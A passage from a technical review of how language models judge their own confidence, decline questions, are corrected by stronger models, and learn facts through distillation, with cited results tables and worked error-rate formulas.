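where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by reporting its real chance of success. The maximum is q², so it also gains from being right more often.

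The models were compared by AUC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The tests were BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions unlike anything in the confidence training.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths AUC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
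| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B after confidence training | 39.5% | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 54.5% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.84 |

In mathematics, the small model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than either of the two much larger models did. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised its AUC to 0.79, so most of the gain came from the confidence reward. But the comparison favours the small model, because Wu and colleagues trained it for this task and only prompted the larger ones.

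The results on factual questions matter more here, but they are weaker. Training on mathematics raised the small model's AUC on these questions from 0.56 to 0.70, which beats Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 (0.66) but not GPT-5. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.46, close to Gemini's poor score of 0.45 but well above Grok's 0.31, so the abstract's claim that it is on par with both models holds only for Gemini.

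The small model also remained far too confident about facts. Wu and colleagues report that with a threshold of 50%, it made the right choice between answering and declining on 54% of questions. It could answer only about 6% correctly, so it must have answered at least 40% of all questions wrongly. Declining every question would have been the right choice 94% of the time. Even so, the wrong-answer rate was about half what it had been before training, which was at least 80% by the same calculation.

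### Whether self-knowledge improves with size

Other researchers have found that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy more closely. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that this match, called calibration, improved with size on multiple-choice questions. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found the same in most of the model families it tested on facts about how things are related. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), where models graded answers and rated their own confidence, the average calibration error was 0.197 for small models and 0.142 for large ones.

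A model's calibration can improve because it gets more answers right, which has little to do with knowing when it is wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence score. Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to this consistently high confidence. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 family on school science questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

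| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.66 |

The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved with size in this family, but much less than calibration did. This ability was near chance for all models below 2 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B was also near chance on these questions (0.51) despite an accuracy of 89%.

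Shen corrected the confidence scores with a formula fitted to 200 questions. This cut the smallest Qwen model's calibration error from 0.497 to 0.022 but left its AUC unchanged, because the formula preserved the order of the scores. The corrected scores gave a fair estimate of the model's overall accuracy but were almost no help in choosing which questions to decline.

A model may be better at detecting its own errors than its stated confidence suggests. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, asked five models whether their own answers were correct and read the probabilities behind the replies. With the simplest version of this method, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.67 on academic questions, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4.1, though it answered only about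 half as many correctly. The two were nearly level on medical questions, at 0.65 and 0.64. On popular misconceptions, GPT-4.1 was well ahead, at 0.71 to 0.57. The models came from different families, so training could account for some of these differences.

Two other papers also found no steady trend. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found a mild but often inconsistent improvement with size. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was better at judging its own answers than one with 1.5 billion, but a model of similar size from another family was not equally reliable.

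The evidence best suggests that larger models know their limits modestly better than smaller ones, mainly those below about 2 billion parameters. Above that, training and the way researchers measure confidence seem to matter at least as much as size. Little evidence suggests that small models generally know their limits better than large ones.

Even if a weak model and a strong one are equally good at judging their own answers, the weak one's answers will be less reliable. For example, the earlier pair of models, with accuracies of 15% and 45%, might each give 60% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, and decline the rest. In 100 questions, the strong model would then give 27 right answers and 11 wrong ones, while the weak model would give 9 right and 17 wrong. The weak model would have to decline many more questions to be as reliable as the strong one.

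### What abstention costs

Any imperfect method of declining to answer also withholds some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA by having each model answer every question twice, check whether its answers agreed, and decline if they did not. The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The incorrect shares are calculated from the published scores.

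| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. This is a good trade for a user if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 10 to avoid 19, a wrong answer would have to do a little over half as much harm as a right answer does good. A leaderboard that counts only accuracy would rank all four models lower after the change.

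Some wrong answers remained because a model can repeat the same mistake, even when it has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of one of two similar scientists, including a detail that ruled out the other. Error rates in one setting ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations, and many errors came from models that correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that familiar associations can override such details. For example, a model may choose Einstein when the description mentions special relativity, even if the model is told that the scientist did not formulate the theory. Teaching a model to decline when it lacks a fact would not prevent these errors.

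A weak model's greater problem is that it has few right answers to give. After confidence training, Wu and colleagues' model could correctly answer about 6% of SimpleQA questions. With perfect judgment about when to answer, it would make no false statements on that test, but it would decline the other 94% of questions.

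## Correcting a weaker model's answers as it gives them

A small model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, but this doesn't supply the facts it lacks. One way to supply them is to have a stronger model correct the weaker one's answers as they are generated. This works only if the stronger model has the right answer, something detects the error, and the weaker model uses the correction. On questions of fact, each of these conditions fails often enough that letting the stronger model answer alone usually produces fewer errors, though it costs more.

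### BLOOM and GPT-4

In 2023, Elaraby and colleagues tried this with BLOOM 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the student and GPT-4 as the teacher. They had GPT-4 write roughly 250 questions on the NBA, the American basketball league, and kept 151, including one about who the league's current commissioner was.

Asking GPT-4 every question would have been expensive, so the researchers developed HaloCheck, a cheaper way to detect when BLOOM might be making something up. BLOOM answers each question five times. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another then compares every pair of answers. The average over the ten pairs is the consistency score, from −1 (total contradiction) to 1 (complete agreement). If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the system asks GPT-4 the question, puts GPT-4's answer in front of the question and has BLOOM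 try again.

| Set-up | Average consistency score |
|---|---|
| BLOOM alone | −0.38 |
| BLOOM after extra training on basketball facts | −0.11 |
| BLOOM given GPT-4's step-by-step answer to every question | 0.41 |
| BLOOM given GPT-4's plain answer to every question | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.72 |

The extra training used 54,000 examples from Wikipedia and Wikidata. It made BLOOM more consistent, but with the threshold at 0 the system still had to call GPT-4 for about 65% of the questions. Even when given GPT-4's answer every time, BLOOM was less consistent than GPT-4 was on its own.

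These scores measure how consistent BLOOM's answers are with one another, not whether they are true. Two annotators rated 500 sets of answers for consistency and truth. HaloCheck's scores correlated at 0.82 with the consistency ratings and 0.67 with the truth ratings, so they accounted for less than half of the variation in the truth ratings. GPT-4's step-by-step answers lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.41, but the researchers still preferred them because they thought these answers led BLOOM to state more facts correctly. The rise from −0.38 to 0.41 is therefore weak evidence of how many false statements GPT-4 removed.

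BLOOM could also become consistent by copying a mistake. GPT-4 first said that the French basketball league LNB Pro A was founded in 1987, and BLOOM repeated the date. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer step by step, it said that the league began in 1921 and took the name Ligue Nationale de Basket in 1987. BLOOM then answered 1921, which the researchers marked as correct. In another case, GPT-4 wrongly said that the Boston Celtics had won the 1958 finals, and BLOOM named the Celtics in all five of its answers.

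The check also misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Before the extra training, BLOOM gave the Oracle Arena as the Golden State Warriors' home in all five of its answers, though the team had moved to the Chase Center. Five matching answers get a high score, which would not have led the system to query GPT-4.

### How many errors remain

A short calculation shows how the steps combine. Suppose the student answers every question and gets a share e of them wrong. A checker, either the teacher or something simpler such as HaloCheck, flags a share r of the student's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The teacher then answers the flagged questions, and the student adopts the teacher's answer in a share u of these cases and otherwise keeps its own. The teacher is right on a share c of the questions the student got wrong and a share k of those the student got right.

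An error disappears only if the checker flags it, the student adopts the teacher's answer, and that answer is right. The chance of all three is r·u·c. A right answer becomes an error only if the checker flags it by mistake and the student then adopts a wrong answer from the teacher, which has a chance of f·u·(1 − k). So

final error rate = e(1 − r·u·c) + (1 − e)·f·u·(1 − k)

Suppose the student gets 60% of questions wrong, and r = 0.8, f = 0.1, u = 0.9, c = 0.7 and k = 0.95. The first term is 0.6 × (1 − 0.504), or 29.8%, and the second adds 0.2%, so about 30% of the final answers are wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one of these invented values.

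| Invented example | Final error rate | Questions sent to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 30% | 52% |
| Teacher knows fewer of the missing answers (c = 0.4) | 43% | 52% |
| Checker catches fewer errors (r = 0.4) | 45% | 28% |
| Student seldom uses the correction (u = 0.15) | 55% | 52% |
| Checker flags half of the right answers (f = 0.5) | 31% | 68% |
| Teacher answers every question itself | 20% | 100% |

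Because r, u and c are multiplied, a low value for any one of them makes the product low. False alarms reduce accuracy only slightly as long as the teacher is reliable on the questions the student can answer, but each one requires a call to the teacher.

With the starting values, the teacher alone would get 20% of the questions wrong, 10 percentage points fewer than the two models together. Keeping the student saves money by avoiding about half of the calls to the teacher, but it doesn't reduce errors. The two models could make fewer errors than the teacher alone only by keeping the student's answers where the student is right and the teacher is wrong. These questions make up 2% of the total here, so even with a perfect checker and a student that adopted every correction, 18% of the answers would still be wrong.

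It is easy to overestimate c, because the student's errors are mostly on the harder questions. In the earlier example of two models with accuracies of 15% and 45%, c was between 0.35 and 0.53. But a checker may tend to flag errors on questions the teacher can answer, and then using the teacher's accuracy on all the student's errors can make the final error rate look too high. The formula is exact only if c is measured on the flagged errors.

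### Spotting a weaker model's errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions and then check one another's answers without seeing a solution. Each checker wrote out its reasoning, then judged the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured how often checkers rejected wrong answers (r) and accepted right ones (1 − f). Neither rate depends on how common errors are, unlike the measure Hron and colleagues used when they found that larger models' hallucinations were harder to detect.

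Weaker models' errors were easier to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same general trend held for reasoning about short texts and for 1,196 college-level knowledge questions. Most of the models doing the checking accepted more than 70% of right answers, regardless of which model wrote them.

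This is encouraging for using a stronger model to correct a weaker one, but the explanation fits mathematics better than facts. The weak models' solutions often contained contradictions and other surface errors, which a checker can notice without knowing the answer. The stronger models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. A wrong birthday given only as a date comes with no reasoning to check for contradictions, so the checker has to know the birthday or find some other sign of error.

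The knowledge questions were also multiple choice, and many called for reasoning as well as recall. On the hard ones, which models got right in only 10% to 30% of attempts, stronger checkers were hardly better than weaker ones. Checkers tended to work out their own answer first and compare it with the one they were given. In 39% of the cases where checkers rejected a right answer to a hard question, they had compared it with a wrong answer of their own.

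A second large comparison found that checking helps less with knowledge than with logic. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They imagined a student that keeps answering until the checker accepts, and measured the improvement as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − student's original accuracy

With the earlier values, 36% of the student's answers would be right and accepted, and 12% would be wrong and accepted. So 36/48, or 75%, of the accepted answers would be right, a gain of 35 points over the student's accuracy of 40%. If the checker caught only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the gain would fall to 10 points.

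The gains were largest for mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle, and smaller for common knowledge, social science and natural science. A teacher can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, which is far easier than solving it, but checking who won an election takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

Repeated attempts have another weakness on factual questions. The gain formula assumes that the student will eventually produce the right answer, which is plausible for a fact the student has stored but recalls unreliably. If the student never stored a person's birthday, it has to guess dates, and a checker that could recognise the right one could have supplied it without the guesses.

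The teacher's lead over the student also matters. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in proofs written by three leading models, then gave the same job to 29 other checkers. The weaker checkers passed nearly every step. Judging by its scores, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Checking proofs is very different from recalling facts, so these figures can't be used to estimate r for dates or names, but they show that a checker can accept nearly all right answers and still miss most errors.

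A consistency check like HaloCheck doesn't need a knowledgeable checker. Kalai and colleagues had models answer SimpleQA questions twice, which gives an idea of how well such a check works on short factual questions. Their results imply that flagging answers that disagree would catch about 68% of GPT-5's errors and also flag 14% of its right answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, it would catch only a third of the errors and flag 8% of the right answers. A small model's guesses may vary more than those of these strong models, which would make them easier to catch. But repeating the question would not reveal an error that the model makes every time, like the Oracle Arena.

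### Errors that both models make

A stronger model can't correct a weaker model's mistake if it makes the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used records from two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
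|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models of similar size or with the same basic design. Even after the researchers allowed for these factors, pairs of accurate models shared the most errors. This slightly favours correcting a weak model, since its mistakes should overlap less with a strong teacher's than another strong model's would.

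Choosing a teacher from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the student's. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

The overlap limits how many errors a teacher can spot. Suppose it checks by answering the question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. It then misses an error only when it makes the same one. If s is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer, then

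r = 1 − (1 − c)·s

With s = 0.6, the teacher flags 82% of the student's errors when c = 0.7 and 64% when c = 0.4. The teacher's own answer is also wrong for some of the errors it flags, so replacing the student's answer with the teacher's doesn't always fix them.

The system can use disagreement more safely by answering only when the student and teacher agree, and declining otherwise. Its wrong-answer rate is then e(1 − c)·s. In the running example, that is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 11%, compared with 20% for the teacher alone. But the system would answer only 38% of the questions correctly, compared with the teacher's 80%, and would decline about half.

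The figures for s come from multiple-choice questions, which probably make shared errors look more common than they are in open recall. Two models that both answer wrongly have only three options to choose from, and one is often more tempting than the others. When Li asked for obscure facts without offering options, the median pair of models from different companies shared no wrong answers. If s is close to zero, agreement between unrelated models is strong evidence that an answer is right.

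Shared errors also make a teacher too generous when it grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others using only their own knowledge. They compared those verdicts with how alike each judge and the model it judged were on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Their measure of likeness is

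similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two models that are each right on half of a set of four-option questions would agree a third of the time by chance. If they in fact agreed 60% of the time, their similarity would be 0.4. The actual measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of just their final choices.

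Judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%. If the 7B model was also right on about 41% of the written questions, the 72B model accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers. That would put r at no more than about 0.49, compared with 0.8 in the worked example. The 7B model was probably less accurate without multiple-choice options, in which case the 72B model missed even more errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues likewise found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from their own family, and that checking helped most when the checker and the answering model came from different families.

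This is a problem for developers, because a larger model from the same company is often the most convenient teacher. The problem is also growing, according to Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Adding more teachers doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

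### Whether the student uses the answer

BLOOM usually seemed to follow GPT-4, but small models can fail to use an answer they are given. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) had four models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters answer a set of questions, first from memory and then with a Wikipedia passage that contained the text of the answer. The table leaves out the smallest model, which got none of the questions right with the passage.

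| Qwen2.5 model | Wrong from memory, right with the passage | Right from memory, still right with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.6% | 58.4% |

With the passage, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered about one in seven of the questions it had previously got wrong, but it got about two in five of those it had previously answered correctly wrong. Its overall accuracy still rose by 4.2 points because it had known only 18.5% of the answers without the passage. When the passages came from an ordinary search system and often lacked the answer, accuracy fell by about 3 points.

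The formula assumes that a student keeps its right answer unless the teacher is wrong, but an easily distracted student can lose a right answer even when the teacher's text confirms it. If 42% of the right answers flagged by mistake were lost in this way, the second term in the worked example would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%. That is still small, but it would be 8.4% if the checker flagged half of the right answers. Sending every question to the teacher as a precaution could therefore lose many right answers.

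Pandey's figures almost certainly underestimate how often students use a teacher's correction. He required an exact match with the expected answer, and more lenient marking raised the 7B model's 14.6% to about 21%. He also counted a passage as containing the answer if the right words appeared in it, even if it didn't answer the question and, for example, mentioned 1987 in connection with something else. About half of the original questions also required combining several facts, which one short passage may not have supplied.

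The four models were also compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which can harm their abilities. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B's score on one set of questions also fell, from 24% without search results to 17.5% with ordinary ones.

*NanoKnow* found that small models answered about twice as many questions correctly when given a relevant passage, so the size of the problem depends on the models and the material. A teacher's direct answer, such as "The league was founded in 1921", should be easier to use than a 100-word encyclopedia passage that mentions 1921 once. BLOOM's examples suggest that a student will often copy such an answer, whether or not it is true.

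Changing the instructions did not help much. In Pandey's tests, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 12.0% when it was told to use the search results, and 12.5% when it was told to use them only if they were useful and otherwise rely on its own knowledge. With no passages, it scored 19.5%. When the models failed despite having a passage that contained the answer, they usually wrote something unrelated to the passage. About a quarter of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures were refusals, which are not false statements.

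A system can avoid the problem by showing the user the teacher's answer instead of having the student rewrite it. That makes u equal to 1 and cuts the final error rate in the worked example from 30% to about 27%. The student then only decides, with the checker's help, which questions it can handle alone. In either design, the correction changes the answer the user sees but not the student itself, which can make the same error again.

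### A teacher that can search

A teacher that searches the web, rather than working from memory, can find facts that neither model knows. The benefit is largest on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, compared with 44% to 49% in the tests without search described earlier.

If search raised c to 0.95 in the worked example and nothing else changed, the final error rate would fall from 30% to 19%, while the teacher alone would be wrong on only 5% of the questions. Most of the remaining errors would come from the student, either because the checker missed them or because the student ignored the correction. As the teacher becomes more reliable, the system loses more accuracy by correcting a weak student's answers instead of having the teacher answer directly.

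Longer answers benefit less. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Outside programming, a judge model picked out claims, looked up their sources and checked that each source existed and supported the claim. The table gives the percentage of checked claims that failed either test. For programming, it gives the percentage of answers that used an invented package, function or similar item.

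| Subject | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.1% | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 92.9% | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 95.7% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 62.5% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 79.5% | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

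Opus, the strongest of the Claude 4.5 models, had an average hallucination rate about 20 points lower than Haiku, the weakest. Giving Opus a search tool lowered the rate by another 30 points. Without search, most of Opus's claims about research and medical guidelines failed the check, so a stronger model that relies only on memory may be a poor source of corrections on specialised subjects.

Opus did slightly worse on programming with search than without it, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. On research questions, where Fan and colleagues recorded the two kinds of failure separately, search helped the two models by very different amounts.

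| Research questions | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Searching nearly eliminated invented references, but the models still attached many claims to real papers that did not support them. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a teacher can find the right paper and still guess at what it says. Claude's claims were better supported than GPT's, possibly because Claude cited encyclopedia pages more often and GPT cited research papers more often.

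These percentages include true claims that the cited source doesn't support, so a model that knows a fact but cites the wrong paper counts as hallucinating. The judge also made mistakes, though it agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source was right and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim.

The conversations also show why a correction should come early. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones, and outside programming the rate of unsupported claims tended to rise as the conversation went on. A model's input includes its own earlier answers, so an uncorrected false statement becomes part of the text it uses to answer the next question. A checker that looks only at the last answer may miss the error because that answer is consistent with the earlier ones.

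Developers could instead give the student the search tool, without a teacher. Fan and colleagues tested search only with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so their results don't show how well a small model would use it. Pandey's results suggest that a small model might find the right page and still miss the answer on it. In that case, a stronger model would be useful mainly for condensing a long document into one short sentence, and the student would need to know little beyond when to ask for help.

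## Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers

Distillation changes the weaker model's parameters, which corrections made during a conversation don't do, so it is the natural way to meet the last premise, that the correction lasts. But experiments from 2026 suggest that one of the most widely used forms of distillation passes on ways of reasoning much better than facts. Training on a stronger model's answers can also make the weaker model state more falsehoods, because it learns to answer questions even when it hasn't stored the facts.

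### Three ways to distil

The simplest method is to train the weaker model, called the student, on text from the stronger model, called the teacher, as if it were any other text. Suppose the teacher can correctly give a minor politician's date of birth and the student cannot. The teacher generates "She was born on 4 May 1961", and developers train the student on that sentence. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even if a company offers the teacher only as an online service.

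Developers who can run the teacher themselves can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. After "She was born on", the teacher might give "4" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among other days. By matching all of these probabilities, the student learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its most likely answer.

Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't write, but in use the student continues its own text, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes an attempt, such as "She was born on 9 May", and the teacher gives its own probabilities at every word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use this method.

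### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To match probabilities, developers need a measure of how far apart the two models are. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a word v, then

forward KL = Σ T(v) × log[T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log[S(v) / T(v)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every word. Forward KL is large when the student assigns a low probability to a word that the teacher rates as likely, and reverse KL is large when the student assigns a high probability to a word that the teacher rates as unlikely. On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL.

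The choice matters most when the student lacks a fact. Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001, and each spreads the rest evenly over the nine wrong answers. A model calculates its probabilities from a score for each answer, and training adjusts those scores. The push on the right answer's score, r being the right answer, is

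forward push = T(r) − S(r)

reverse push = S(r) × (reverse KL − log[S(r) / T(r)])

The forward push is 0.99 − 0.001, or about 0.99. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 4.59 and the logarithm of 0.001/0.99 is −6.90, so the reverse push is 0.001 × 11.49, or about 0.011. Forward KL pushes the right answer up about 86 times as hard as reverse KL. Armandpour and colleagues point out that because the reverse push is multiplied by S(r), it can strengthen a word the student already gives a high probability, but can do little in one step to introduce a new one.

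The next table repeats the calculation for students that start with different probabilities of the right answer.

| Student's probability of the right answer | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 (no preference among the ten) | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 |

Reverse KL gives the strongest training signal when the student already partly favours the right answer. It should therefore be better at fixing recall failures, where the student sometimes produces the fact, than at teaching facts the student never stored.

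### Random tables as facts

Ordinary tests can't easily show whether a student has learned facts or skills, because most questions need both. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separates the two by using random lookup tables as facts. Each table gives one digit for every pair of digits. No rule connects the entries, so a model has to learn each one. To combine 1234 with 5678, the model looks up 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, then writes the four results.

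The skill was combining several lookups. In a chain, each step uses the result of the previous one. In a tree, the model works out separate branches and joins them later, so it has to go back to earlier results.

The student knew 20 tables and could follow chains, but it had not seen the other five tables or any trees. Tang and Yang made teachers by giving copies of the student more training. One learned the five new tables, and another learned to solve trees using the old tables. Both were almost perfect at what they had learned. Tang and Yang then distilled each teacher into the student, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and repeated the experiment with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

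Students of the tree teacher solved 79% of problems with tree shapes that neither they nor the teacher had seen in training. In a control run, where the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, students solved 0.7%. Students of the table teacher correctly answered only 13% of single lookups in the new tables and 0.5% of seven-step chains that used only new tables. Even with 32 attempts at each single lookup, they found the right answer at least once for only 16% of the lookups.

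Limited storage capacity can't explain this. The five new tables hold 500 digits, or about 1,700 bits, while even the smallest model could store more than a billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. The teacher was also the same size as the student, and it had learned the tables.

The researchers then changed the measure of divergence but still had the student write the attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

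| Measure | Lookups in new tables | Trees of new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 11% | 77% |
| Forward KL | 54% | 76% |
| ToDi, a mixture of the two | 64% | 86% |

For Gemma-2-2B, forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 33% to 94%. Results were almost the same whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, so the direction of the divergence accounted for most of the difference in factual accuracy.

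With reverse KL, the student did learn part of the tables. An answer counted as right only if all four digits were correct, so in one published example the student's 0135 was wrong because the first digit should have been 8. If Qwen3-4B's mistakes were spread evenly over the entries, 11% accuracy on whole answers would mean about 58% accuracy on single digits, and 54% would mean about 86%.

Tang and Yang attribute the failure to the weak push that reverse KL gives to answers the student assigns very low probability. But they also say the student spreads its probability over digits it can't tell apart. A student that assigned equal probability to ten digits would get a push of about 0.6, as in the table above, so the weak push is probably not the whole explanation.

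The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B on real facts. They trained a teacher on 809 questions about events and other information from 2026, after the student's training data ended, and it then answered 85% of them correctly. The student's accuracy was 11.3% before distillation from this teacher and 9.6% after. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, but its factual accuracy was again slightly lower, at 10.8%. The mathematics gain is only 13 problems, and the student of the facts teacher also gained four of these problems.

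The factual training failed the masking test described earlier, because the student could not answer even the exact questions used in training. The student did better on the lookups it learned with forward KL. It could still do them without the teacher and in combinations of digits it had not practised, so it had learned table entries and not just replies to particular prompts. Tang and Yang didn't try forward KL on the real facts, so it may not restore them as well as it restored random digits.

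On-policy distillation with reverse KL may still teach facts in some settings. Tang and Yang cite an experiment in which a model learned new facts from a copy of itself that had the information in its input.

### What the student takes from the teacher instead

If on-policy distillation passes on few facts, its benefit may not depend on the teacher's answers being right. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) tested this by selecting training problems according to whether the teacher could solve them. Distillation from a teacher that had been trained further helped even when the teacher had solved none of the problems, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help even when it had solved all of them.

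*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that students mostly became more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The researchers used mathematics problems to distill an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model into students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In all 27 combinations of student, training method and problem set they tested, the trained student's accuracy on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. Problems it had not solved in any of those attempts accounted for at most an eighth of the gain.

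For factual questions, this is like helping the student recall facts it already has without adding new ones. Both papers are mainly about reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the calculation above, in which reverse KL has the strongest effect on answers to which the student already assigns non-negligible probability.

A stronger teacher isn't always better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and found that the strongest was the least effective. The researchers suggest that its reasoning differed too much from the student's.

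### When the teacher is unsure too

The teachers in the table experiment were almost perfect. A real teacher may be uncertain about the obscure facts that its student lacks, and in that case forward KL trains the student to match the teacher's uncertainty.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared forward KL distillation with ordinary next-word training at two stages of training a 1-billion-parameter student. When the student started from scratch, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller set of high-quality text, distillation still improved reasoning, but no version matched ordinary training on factual recall.

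With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the average score on six reasoning tests was 36% after distillation and 26% after ordinary training. On three tests of factual recall, the average was 29.0% after distillation and 30.3% after ordinary training. Distillation can therefore improve a student's overall results while leaving it slightly worse at recalling facts than ordinary training would.

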